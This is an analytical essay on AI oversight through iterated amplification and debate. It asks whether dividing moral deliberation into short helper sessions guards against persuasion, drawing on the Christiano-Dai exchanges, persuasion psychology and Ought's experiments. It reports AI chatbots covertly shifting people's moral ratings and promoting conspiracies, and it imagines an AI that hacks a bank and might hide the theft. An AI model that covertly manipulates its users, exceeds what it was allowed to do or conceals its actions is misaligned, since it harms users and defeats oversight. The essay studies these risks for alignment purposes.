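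| Experiment | Exposure | Wait before follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | three exchanges | two months | nearly all |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 9 minutes on average | one month | 36 to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | median of 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

The table shows no sign that longer conversations produce more durable changes, but the topics and waiting times also differ, so such an effect could still exist. A proper test would randomly assign people to shorter or longer conversations on the same topic and follow both groups for the same period.

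Short sessions end before persuasion has had much time to fade. A helper reads a persuasive fragment and sends a reply up the tree within the hour, when the effect is near its peak. If the effect on the scholar fades as it did in Hackenburg's experiments, most of it will be gone long before the scholar reports to the panel. But whoever persuaded the scholar can write again next month. The panel could get some of the same benefit from helpers by asking them to confirm their answers several weeks later, although a helper who remembers the first answer may feel bound to repeat it.

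Time also allows other people to intervene. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The system could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief. A scholar might come across such a correction in the second year of deliberation, but a helper who heard the false argument in their only session would already have given their answer.

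Some conversations make people less sure of their views without persuading them of different ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether AI systems could strengthen or weaken people's existing views. The systems only reduced confidence, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. This might be harmless or even useful for the panel, but it becomes dangerous if someone else tries to persuade a participant who is still unsure.

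### What haste does to judgment

People often reject a weak argument because they think of objections to it, so interrupting their thinking makes the argument more persuasive. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) played students recorded arguments about tuition fees while asking them to keep track of Xs that flashed on a screen. Mildly distracted students agreed with strong arguments and disagreed with weak ones. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* reports that when the distraction was heavy, the strength of the arguments made no difference to students' agreement. Distraction therefore made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, because it interrupted students' objections to the weak arguments and their favourable thoughts about the strong ones. Psychologists later found that giving people more time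 to think about a message removed this effect.

Evidence for the wider theory behind this experiment is mixed. A large replication project, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), failed to reproduce a related finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of an argument. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) reproduced it using materials and procedures they considered more suitable. The theory may well be right, but the effect seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

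People can also fail to object when they have plenty of time. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but an AI system wrote every reply. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Many saw little point in arguing because they thought AI had no real opinions to change. Anna's helper, who receives a fragment from a stranger and cannot reply, may also see little point in objecting.

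Time to think also helps people recognise false news. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,635 people to judge immediately whether headlines were true while holding a pattern in memory, then let them reconsider without a time limit. People believed false headlines less after reconsidering, but believed true ones about as much as before. Reflection did not make them more partisan, which counts against the idea that people mainly use reasoning to defend their own side.

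The benefit does not extend to every kind of falsehood. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022) found that extra thought made no difference to belief in well-known conspiracy theories and improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones only for some participants. Someone who already believes a conspiracy theory may use the additional time to remember why they believe it.

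Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found a similar result for vision in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to mislead ten image-recognition models, then showed the photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds. The alterations made people less accurate. To check that the alterations were not merely making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also showed pictures for which neither available answer was right, such as an aeroplane that participants had to call a cat or a dog. People were more likely than chance to choose the answer the alteration was designed to suggest. This bias was significant in their fast responses but not in their slow ones, and the alterations generally did not fool viewers who had unlimited time.

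Later work suggests that a longer look does not fully protect people. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even with unlimited viewing time, people chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance. The alteration nudged their judgment but did not make them mistake a vase for a cat.

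None of these experiments shows that an hour is too short, because they compare a few seconds or less with enough time to look or think properly. In a session, the time available for each claim is probably what matters. A helper given 15,000 words would spend the whole hour reading quickly and have no time to object, while a helper given 500 words could read them in two minutes and spend the other 58 testing them. A strict limit on what people see can therefore undo much of the harm that a time limit causes, provided that the organiser doesn't fill each helper's hour with 30 such fragments.

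An unhurried helper may still lack the context needed to form an objection, and without that context, intuition and reasoning are less able to check each other. Participants in the experiments on haste received complete headlines and arguments, so the experiments did not test whether someone can use an hour well when other people hold most of the relevant material.

### Repetition and prolonged pressure

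Repetition is the clearest case in which more exposure does more harm. People are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, even when the repetition adds no evidence, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. Students rated plausible statements in three sessions over several weeks and came to find the repeated ones more credible. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted facts people knew.

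The illusory truth effect grows with each repetition, but by less each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), Hassan and Barber repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter increased belief the most. The effect also fades over time. In *The trajectory of truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones at all four intervals, by an average of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference shrank as the interval grew.

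Repetition can also affect moral judgment. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted people descriptions of wrongdoing by companies over about two weeks. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, they report that people judged familiar misdeeds less wrong than new ones, even though nobody had argued that the behaviour was acceptable. This is a small, measurable example of value drift, and a scholar who reads about the same injustice every week for ten years could be especially exposed to it.

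Helpers who serve for only one session avoid most of this, much as short terms of office keep lobbyists from working on the same official for decades. The protection depends on helpers having no memory of earlier sessions, so a panel that hires the same people every day loses it. An attacker could also repeat a claim within a one-hour session and get the largest single increase in belief.

Repeated short sessions can also change what people want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,400 American adults, most of whom were assigned to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI system. Each of these participants had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, none longer than 20 turns. The flattering system made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

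Data from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could show how opinions change over a series of sessions. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI system once a week for four weeks, and reported after each conversation how far they thought their views had changed. More than 2,600 people had registered, but the dataset includes only those who completed every session. People who disliked being challenged may have left early, which would leave a sample easier to persuade than the public.

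Police interrogations provide stark evidence about prolonged pressure. *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) examined 125 proven false confessions in the United States. In the 44 cases with a known interrogation length, the average was 16.3 hours, and more than 80 percent lasted over six hours. Routine interrogations rarely last longer than two hours.

If the risk of a false confession were the same in every hour, long interrogations should account for a smaller share of false confessions. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 interrogations last one hour and 50 last twelve. The long ones then account for 600 of the 1,550 hours, so at a constant risk they would produce about 39 percent of the false confessions. A share above 80 percent suggests that the risk rises as suspects become exhausted and lose hope of leaving.

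There are other explanations. About four-fifths of the cases Drizin and Leo studied were murders, which police investigate more intensively than most crimes. Interrogators may also give up on some suspects after an hour but keep pressing those they are convinced are guilty, using harsher tactics as well as more time. And an innocent person may hold out for many hours before giving in, which doesn't show that a shorter interrogation would have been safe. Because the length of an interrogation depends partly on how the suspect responds, we can't tell from these cases how much of the danger comes from time itself.

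Most people who confess falsely also know they are innocent. They give in to escape the pressure, and often retract the confession once the pressure ends. Their behaviour changes without a change in their beliefs, much less their values. A minority come to doubt their own memories, which is closer to the corruption that worries Dai.

Even a session of a few minutes can leave someone wrong about what they have just done, particularly if they were hurrying. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key during a typing task. All the students were innocent, but 69 percent signed a confession and 28 percent seemed to believe it. When the typing had been fast and a supposed witness claimed to have seen the mistake, every student signed and 65 percent seemed to believe it. Pressing the wrong key is a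 minor and plausible mistake, so these figures can't be applied to murder suspects.

### Opinions and deep values

Most of these experiments measure opinions about policies or beliefs about facts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot.

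The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and were 6.8 two weeks later. In a group of 26, ratings that it had tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral conversations barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the manipulation.

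These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move toward the average when people rate the same act again, because some of the original answers were extreme by chance. The neutral condition is a poor comparison because its ratings started near the middle of the scale on average. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every act would be a simpler test.

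Even if the whole effect is real, participants could have changed their rating of one manager's conduct without changing their view of fairness. Their opinions about how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently. In political persuasion, too, a shift on a rating scale may mean little for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on people's attitudes did not correlate with its effects on their actions. Before calling the moral changes corruption, researchers would also need to know whether participants would take back their new ratings if they learned what the chatbot had been trying to do.

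None of the research on persuasion, haste, repetition or interrogation measures lasting change in people's deepest values, such as whom they care about or what they would sacrifice for others. The longest follow-up among the AI experiments was ten months, far short of the scholar's ten years. The covert chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, which is consistent with an effect that keeps growing or one that levels off. If every further eight weeks added the same amount, ten years would move people by about 2.2 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to a position more extreme than about 98 percent of the population. If the effect levelled off after the first few weeks, as the effects of repetition and conversation often do, the total shift would still be small after ten years.

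## What understanding is lost when nobody sees the whole question?

A strict limit on what helpers see may protect them from persuasion, but it also takes away abilities that depend on seeing the whole problem. Dai's example is translation. A fluent translator reads the French sentence *Il m'a posé un lapin* and writes "He stood me up", but helpers who each translated one word would produce something like "He put down a rabbit". She can't write out her knowledge for them, because she learned most of it from thousands of sentences rather than as rules, and she can use it only when she reads a whole sentence.

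### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed dividing questions anyway. Nobody in the group would read a whole sentence, so the group's translations would get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the group might know no French and be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer", a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

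A person who sees only part of the question still contributes some common sense. In one of Christiano's examples, a helper has to list facts that connect humans, age and the ocean, and replies that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. The helper uses ordinary knowledge of children without learning who wants the fact or why.

Christiano hoped that enough of these small contributions could add up to reasoning about anything, much as a computer made of simple switches can run any program, but he did not know whether they would or whether the group would get stuck. If people can reason about anything, a sufficient set of questions exists, because the set could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. The difficulty is finding a set small enough to check for attacks.

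A group that reasons well may still lack knowledge, which Christiano hoped it could get from outside. The group that no longer knows French can hire a translator. But the translator has to read the whole letter, and if it corrupts her, her translation may pass the corruption on to the group. Christiano granted that the group would still have to weigh the benefits of outside help against the risks. The advantage he saw was that this risk might be handled separately from the problem of training the system itself.

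### Large pieces or small ones

Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that helping people is like translating. To help someone, Dai forms a picture of that person from the available information and general knowledge of people. Dai then uses this picture to interpret the request, and looks for an action that serves the request, respects the person's values and leaves them in control. Dai could name these steps but not explain how to carry them out.

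Suppose a panel member writes, "Find out whether people would mind leaving." An assistant who has worked with her knows she is worried about sending settlers against their will. A helper who receives only "Would people mind leaving?" might look up surveys about moving house. Dai expected the group to be too literal in this way without realizing it, since someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings.

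A person given a large piece of the question can use everything they know about language, other people and being helpful, but the piece is also large enough to contain an argument that corrupts them. A small piece is safer to read but leaves most of that knowledge unused. Consulting outsiders doesn't avoid this tradeoff. Large pieces may corrupt the outsiders, and the group would then learn from corrupted teachers, but the group won't learn enough if it gives them only small pieces. Dai concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely, at least not in any way clear to Dai.

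The dilemma depends on there being no safe middle size. One participant in the discussion was unsure whether a workable compromise existed, and another asked Dai at what size the pieces became a problem. A safe middle size may well exist for idioms. The sentence about the rabbit has five words, and one participant suggested letting helpers read grammatical phrases of up to ten. Saunders estimated that the uncertain range for arbitrary phrases was about two to seven words, so a five-word idiom might be safe to show whole. But understanding what the panel member meant about leaving takes far more than ten words of background. Nobody has measured how large a piece must be before it becomes dangerous, or before moral understanding returns.

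### What Christiano still claimed

Part of the disagreement came from the word "corrigible", as Dai later acknowledged in a note on the post. Dai had assumed that a corrigible helper must understand its user about as well as a person would. One example was an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not realising that its user thinks this is wrong. Christiano considered this a mistake by a cooperative system. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would object.

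On this view, the small set of basic reasoning steps at the core of the group needs only to avoid starting harmful searches and to become more competent as the group grows, including at understanding the user and noticing ambiguity. Christiano agreed that reliably detecting ambiguities and errors was beyond a small core, and he wasn't optimistic about finding one that was already good at understanding people. He expected those abilities to come later, from more computation and more information about the world.

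Dai doubted that they would come in time. People start with expectations about what others value, partly inherited and partly learned, and they revise these expectations by a process in the brain that nobody can write down. The group would have to improvise a substitute for this process. The group might then understand people's values less well than an ordinary person does, and might also be worse at improving its own methods. Christiano replied that the group could admit ignorance or pass the problem to some other process. Dai objected that the group might not be competent enough to know when to do this.

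Christiano's best argument for the panel is that being cautious takes less understanding than making a good decision. He argued that it takes little philosophical skill to notice that a binding agreement will constrain all future behaviour, even if it takes great sophistication to tell which agreements are good. Anna's helpers wouldn't need to understand what settlements are for to recognise that nobody can recall a settlement ship. A group with a poor grasp of human values could therefore still advise the panel to wait.

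It would be much less useful for deciding what to do after the wait. Christiano acknowledged that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress, because people would not be able to automate it. He was aiming for an AI system that could discuss that risk sensibly with its users. He also acknowledged that value drift during deliberation would remain unsolved. These limits are reasonable for an AI assistant whose users can do the moral thinking themselves, but a panel that uses short sessions to do its moral thinking has no one else to do it.

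### Rebuilding a picture from small pieces

People can break the task of recognising a cat into small steps, even though it seems as indivisible as understanding a sentence. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a game in which two players see a photograph and a judge does not. One player argues that it shows a cat and the other that it shows a dog. Both may lie, but each may reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. In the published example, the honest player says that a small green patch is the cat's eye. The liar calls it a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the patch. The honest player tended to win in informal games at OpenAI, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar time to invent details.

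*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano's account of three rounds he played. A claim such as "It's a cat because it has pointy ears" was followed by a claim that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to claims about single pixels. Christiano took this as strong evidence that a group could work up from the pixels and identify the animal even though no member had seen it.

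In a version with handwritten digits, the judge was a program trained to recognise them from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar each declared a digit and took turns choosing which pixels the judge saw, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games.

In both games, however, the players see the whole picture and know which details to point out. A group that builds its answer from individual pixels has nobody who can do this. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* gives some idea of the difference. It divides each picture into 36 squares and shows a program four of them. Averaging the program's guesses over all 58,905 ways to choose the four squares is a crude way to combine small views.

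| Pictures | One random view | Average of all views | Whole picture | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 85% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 90.5% | 53% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 39.3% | 49.1% | 70.9% | 31% |

The three middle columns show the percentage of correct answers. The figures for the whole picture come from a separate program trained on complete pictures. Combining small views recovered most of the missing accuracy for digits but less than a third for photographs. A tree of helpers might do better, because one helper's answer can determine where the next one looks.

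The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which squares it saw. When an agent that had seen the whole photograph picked the four squares that best supported the full-picture program's answer, the judge was right 70.2 percent of the time, almost as often as that program. This figure is an upper limit, since some of the chosen squares may have misled the judge into the right answer. When the agent instead picked whichever squares would make the judge most confident of any answer, accuracy fell to 40.9 percent, barely better than with a random view. Four squares can therefore be enough, but only if someone who has seen the whole picture chooses them honestly. If nobody on the panel's side has seen the whole question, the people most likely to choose what the panel sees are outsiders with a stake in the answer.

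The method does not work at all for some judgments. A commenter on Christiano's argument pointed out that people can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to say how the faces differ. An honest player in that position could not point to a specific difference.

A player who tried the cat-and-dog game several times also found that revealing a pixel can settle whether it is dark, but doesn't help when both sides agree that it is and disagree about whether the dark patch is a nose or chest fur. In one round with an ambiguous drawing, one player honestly saw a cat and the other saw a dog, so they had no clear-cut factual disagreement for a pixel to resolve. Moral disagreements are often like this. Two people can agree on how many settlers will die on the voyage and still disagree about whether the voyage is a sacrifice or a crime.

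### Reasoning that is no longer human

Even when small pieces add up to the right answer, the group does not reach it as a person would. Saunders concluded that AI trained on a low-bandwidth overseer would no longer learn to reason from humans, but would learn from what humans had worked out about how to reason explicitly. Dai similarly concluded that in the early stages of amplification, the system would lack an ordinary understanding of language, human values and common sense, so its deliberations must be very alien. Dai wished that Christiano had warned readers to throw out their old intuitions.

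This makes mistakes harder to find. A programmer fixing translation software can read one of its sentences and recognize that it is nonsense. A group working only from explicit rules of grammar and meaning can't check sentences this way. Dai asked what would happen if linguists had overlooked an important concept, such as implicature (what speakers convey without stating it). All the helpers would lack that concept, so consulting more helpers would not reveal the gap.

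Saunders suggested that when a customer returned a bad translation, the group could trace the error back through the tree to the step that caused it. Dai replied that the cause might not lie in any one step. If the group had weighed two meanings of a sentence in two enormous sets of subquestions and picked the wrong meaning, it would have trouble telling which of the thousands of small judgments to change. Christiano did not expect to repair the tree this way. He preferred to keep a record of past errors and let later decisions draw on it.

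Both remedies need someone to report the error, and moral conclusions have no customers to report faults. Philosophers often test a moral theory by applying it to a particular case and asking whether the result seems monstrous. But somebody has to see enough of the case to be horrified by it, as with the theorist's plan for a golden age, and a description that complete could also contain an attack on that person's values.

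### Losses that more work can repair

An answer can depend on every part of a question without anyone having to see all the parts. Suppose 20 people each hold a coin, and the panel wants to know whether the number of heads is odd. Turning over any one coin changes the answer. But the first person can whisper "odd" or "even" to the second, who updates the word and passes it on, and the last person will have the right answer. This works because everyone knows the rule for updating the word, whereas the translator can't state the rule she uses.

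When people can state the rule, dividing the work takes longer but loses little else. In Christiano's scheme for translation, helpers ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, search a collection of texts for similar phrases, and check each possible meaning against how other writers use the phrase. They would need many steps to do what the translator does in a second, but they would probably find the right meaning of the rabbit sentence. They might miss that the phrase is informal, unless somebody thought to ask.

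Weighing moral considerations is partly like this. Suppose that 20 considerations bear on whether to launch the settlement ships. If the weight of each one does not depend on the others, 20 helpers can assess one each and Anna can add up the results. But the weight of one consideration often does depend on others. A high risk of death on the voyage, for example, matters more if the passengers are children who could not consent. To look for such connections, the panel could assign a helper to each of the 190 possible pairs, or to each of the 1,140 groups of three. If the weight of each consideration depends on the entire combination, checking pairs is not enough, and there are more than a million combinations to examine.

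A wise person does not work through a million combinations either. They form an overall view of the situation, and it is hard to know how good that view is. Where researchers can check predictions against results, as in medicine, simple scoring formulas have often done as well as experts who consider each case as a whole. The panel should therefore regret losing the scholar's overall impression less. But people trust a formula because of its record of correct predictions, and nobody has such a record for decisions about settling other stars.

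The work of noticing that a question is badly posed is harder to divide among helpers. An exchange between Christiano and Dai is an example. Christiano had warned about asking what the user wants and then asking what behavior is best according to those values. Dai at first assumed that the description of the values would include uncertainty about them, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake, and so thought Christiano was making a different point. Dai guessed that the passage had also confused more than 80 percent of readers. Two specialists who had the complete text and could question each other needed several exchanges to find the problem, so a helper who received only the second question would have had little chance of finding it.

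The panel can recover some of this ability by inviting helpers to object. A helper asked what humanity would lose by waiting a thousand years could reply that "humanity" is ambiguous, since the people alive today would lose much more than their descendants. Other faults appear only when someone compares the question with its purpose. After two years of work, the scholar might realise that the panel should first have asked who has the right to decide for everyone else. None of Anna's three subquestions would lead a helper to that thought. Anna is more likely to have it because she has seen the panel's question, but she has only an hour and three short answers. Giving her helpers more of the background would make them more likely to notice the fault, but would weaken the protection from dividing the question.

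### What people know but cannot say

The losses that more sessions can't repair involve knowledge that nobody has managed to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, and he began *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He distinguished what a person attends to from the clues they rely on to do so. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on the shape of the nose and the spacing of the eyes, usually without being able to describe either.

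In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi drew on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes, which had shown that a part looks different within a whole than it does alone. He also argued that people destroy a part's meaning when they focus entirely on it. A pianist who starts watching her fingers may lose her sense of the music. She can get it back by listening to the music again, but in meta-execution each helper examines one part closely and nobody afterwards returns to the whole.

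Tacit knowledge also affects how well people apply a lesson to new cases. In the discussion below Dai's post, one participant described an awkward friend who, on dates, read clever replies from slips of paper when he ran out of things to say. Telling him to stop was easy, but it was much harder to explain what was wrong with the slips in a way that would keep him from making similar mistakes. The participant expected similar losses of understanding when a person's judgment passes through many assistants who mean well but do not share that person's sense of a situation. Christiano agreed that people have a great deal of implicit knowledge, but did not think these examples showed that an AI system needs human ways of seeing things to be safe.

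That reply helps the panel less than it helps a designer of AI systems, because the panel wants good moral judgment as well as safety. Some philosophers distinguish knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong, which includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. Three reliable helpers gave answers that favor waiting, so Anna may know that the ships should wait. But if an engineer then announces a ship that can turn back within its first fifty years, Anna will struggle to say whether the advice still holds. She would have to send out new questions, while the scholar could probably answer at once.

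Polanyi's argument does not show that tacit moral judgment is sound. Prejudice is often tacit too, and people who have to state their reasons sometimes find that they have none. A slaveholder's immediate sense of who counted as a person was as hard to put into words as a translator's feel for French. Dividing a question filters out tacit wisdom along with tacit prejudice, and the panel cannot separate them.

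### Learning by living through something

People learn some moral facts mainly through experience. Shah raised this point about Dai's suggestion of relying on idealised humans in a safe and familiar environment. He said that in many situations he would rather trust the people in them than people reasoning about them from a distance. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah accepted this and said he had wrongly thought the safe environment was meant to keep dangerous experiences away from people, rather than to let them have such experiences once they were ready.

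But he gave an example, which Christiano's answer does not fully cover, of how people may avoid the lessons they most need. An idealised person deciding whether to permit waterboarding would choose not to undergo it, even though the experience matters for deciding what should happen to real people.

Experiments support the idea that experience changes such judgments. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments on interrogation methods. People feeling a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely than others to call it torture or unethical. The methods were exposure to cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement, according to Loewenstein's university, Carnegie Mellon. The difference could arise because people in pain overestimate the suffering or because comfortable people underestimate it. If the second explanation is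 right, a helper who has never been dangerously cold starts with a factual error about the suffering, and reasoning carefully about the definition of torture will not correct it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Torture* reports that the effect was also brief, disappearing soon after the pain ended. A scholar who spent one winter night outdoors in the second year of deliberation might lose the lesson long before writing the report. A helper could answer questions about exposure to cold while sitting in a cold room, and an hour would be plenty. For experiences like this, a short session could be better than a long study, provided the organiser includes the experience and the helper knows what the question is about.

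Nobody can understand some other experiences from a one-hour session, such as years of solitary confinement or raising a child in a place with no way out. The panel can ask people who have lived through such things, just as the group without French can ask a translator. Their testimony can correct a helper's estimate of how bad something is, although the helper may still not grasp why. For the settlement ships, nobody can give that testimony yet, because no one has lived in a settlement that people on Earth cannot reach. The scholar lacks that experience too. A trial settlement closer to Earth could supply part of it, but only after its members had lived there for years.

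## Can a chain of short sessions do the work of a long one?

Nobody can pass on years of lived experience in an hour, but people can pass on a lot of other knowledge. A student can learn in a few months the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out. The panel might therefore hope that a line of helpers, each starting where the previous one stopped, would eventually get as far as the scholar who works for ten years. That depends on whether each helper can learn enough in one session to add something new.

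### The one-day learner

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic but could understand algebra by the end of a day. Each copy works for one day and then stops for good. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He chose this method because he saw no everyday analogy that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, in the way that thinking of acceleration helps people grasp a second derivative. Even if there were one, such a person would be very unlikely to think of it.

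The copies could succeed by mechanically running an intelligent program that none of them understood. Yudkowsky ruled that out because a system made of good parts is not necessarily good. The one-day limit came from Christiano's plan for training AI, in which researchers could not collect enough examples if each took a person a month. Yudkowsky was not sure that people of slightly below-average intelligence, living for one day each, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

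He also argued that amplification cannot take a reasoner past its own limit. A network playing Go might find a better move each time it goes over a position, but only up to a point. Researchers could train a second network to produce the result of 100 passes directly, then run it for 200 more. This would save time but leave the limit unchanged, because the network would get no outside feedback on which moves win games.

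Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that even people with only a short time each would eventually "converge to good enough answers". He thought experiments should settle the question, though not with the example of inventing new algorithms, which was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

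### A week or ten minutes

In the comments on the essay, one reader doubted that short sessions could replace a year of first-rate scientific work on a problem such as copying a human mind onto a computer. Another asked whether one scientist with a year would really outdo 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each. The 100,000 could divide the problem into possible approaches, and each approach into the conditions it must meet and the hypotheses it relies on.

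The doubter accepted that the week-long scientists could probably do it, but did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. The worry was the time it takes to catch up, not a shortage of labour, since the ten million would put in about 800 years of full-time work between them. The doubter mentioned a story about alchemists who spend much of their lives learning what earlier alchemists discovered. A scientist with a week can spend two days catching up and still have most of the week left, but if catching up takes ten minutes, scientists with ten minutes each will contribute nothing, however many there are.

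Catching up may also take longer as the work goes on. Another commenter could imagine a scientist spending the whole week learning earlier results, then being replaced by a successor who does the same.

The defender of short sessions replied that nobody has to hold a whole theory in their head. If a theory says that the world must satisfy two conditions, a different person can handle each one. Instead of relying on a flash of insight, the group can generate a huge number of ideas and test them, as long as it can do so safely. The defender claimed that people can divide up any knowledge they can state formally, because intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps also reach. This argument doesn't cover tacit knowledge, and the defender accepted that a group would have to relearn from scratch any skill that exists only in one person's brain.

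One participant forecast that people would learn to break such tasks into tiny pieces, and that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether any had appeared. The forecaster was happy with the progress on easier questions but admitted it had been much slower than hoped.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris proposed a game that would test the idea on people. A team receives a hard programming problem, and each player works on it for ten minutes, then passes it to someone who has never seen it. His example was to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He did not know how to solve it but was 75 percent confident he could solve it alone in five hours. The first player might list three approaches and leave instructions for later players to investigate one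 each and for another to choose between their summaries. Shlegeris guessed that some work, such as building the visible parts of a website, would take less than twice as long this way. He expected turns of ten seconds to be hopeless and turns of two weeks to be much easier.

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, ran the relay between September and November 2018 as part of a larger project on trees like Anna's. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical tree in which everybody has 15 minutes and 100 helpers, so two levels of helpers can put about 2,500 hours of work into an answer. The relay had a single line of players instead of a tree, and they shared a document for notes and an editor for code.

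The 103 volunteers started 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. Most of the problems would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The relay teams solved four in 48 hours of total work. At the solo rate, that would have been enough time for 32 to 144 problems. This comparison is unfair to the relay because Ought spread the players thinly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five turns. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and its players had no practice at dividing problems. It concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person working alone.

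In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took a player's whole ten-minute turn. Some teams began to cross out dead ends and label their notes, and players spent a few entire turns tidying up. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

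Mistakes were also hard to find. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total and made substantial progress. But one line of their program stayed wrong until the end because nobody could both understand the program and search it for mistakes in ten minutes. Another team failed because its answer was off by one part in a hundred million.

The teams had as much trouble with the mathematics as with the programming. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, so he drew no conclusion about the wider theory. People at Ought had also discussed a much harder test, in which participants with little time would solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. One researcher who followed the work did not expect a small group to manage this without extra help, such as software that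 divides the questions or stores answers for reuse.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

A group that is bad at producing answers in short sessions might still be good at checking them. Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the group rejected the claim.

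Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they judged cases with up to two levels of evidence, the group judged 69 percent of the claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. A panel that mainly fears being misled might accept rejecting that many true claims in order to catch nearly all the false ones.

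The 69 percent overstates accuracy, however, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. Judges who had seen no evidence scored 55 percent under the same procedure. With other rules, accuracy on the two-level cases fell to between 55 and 67 percent, mainly because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

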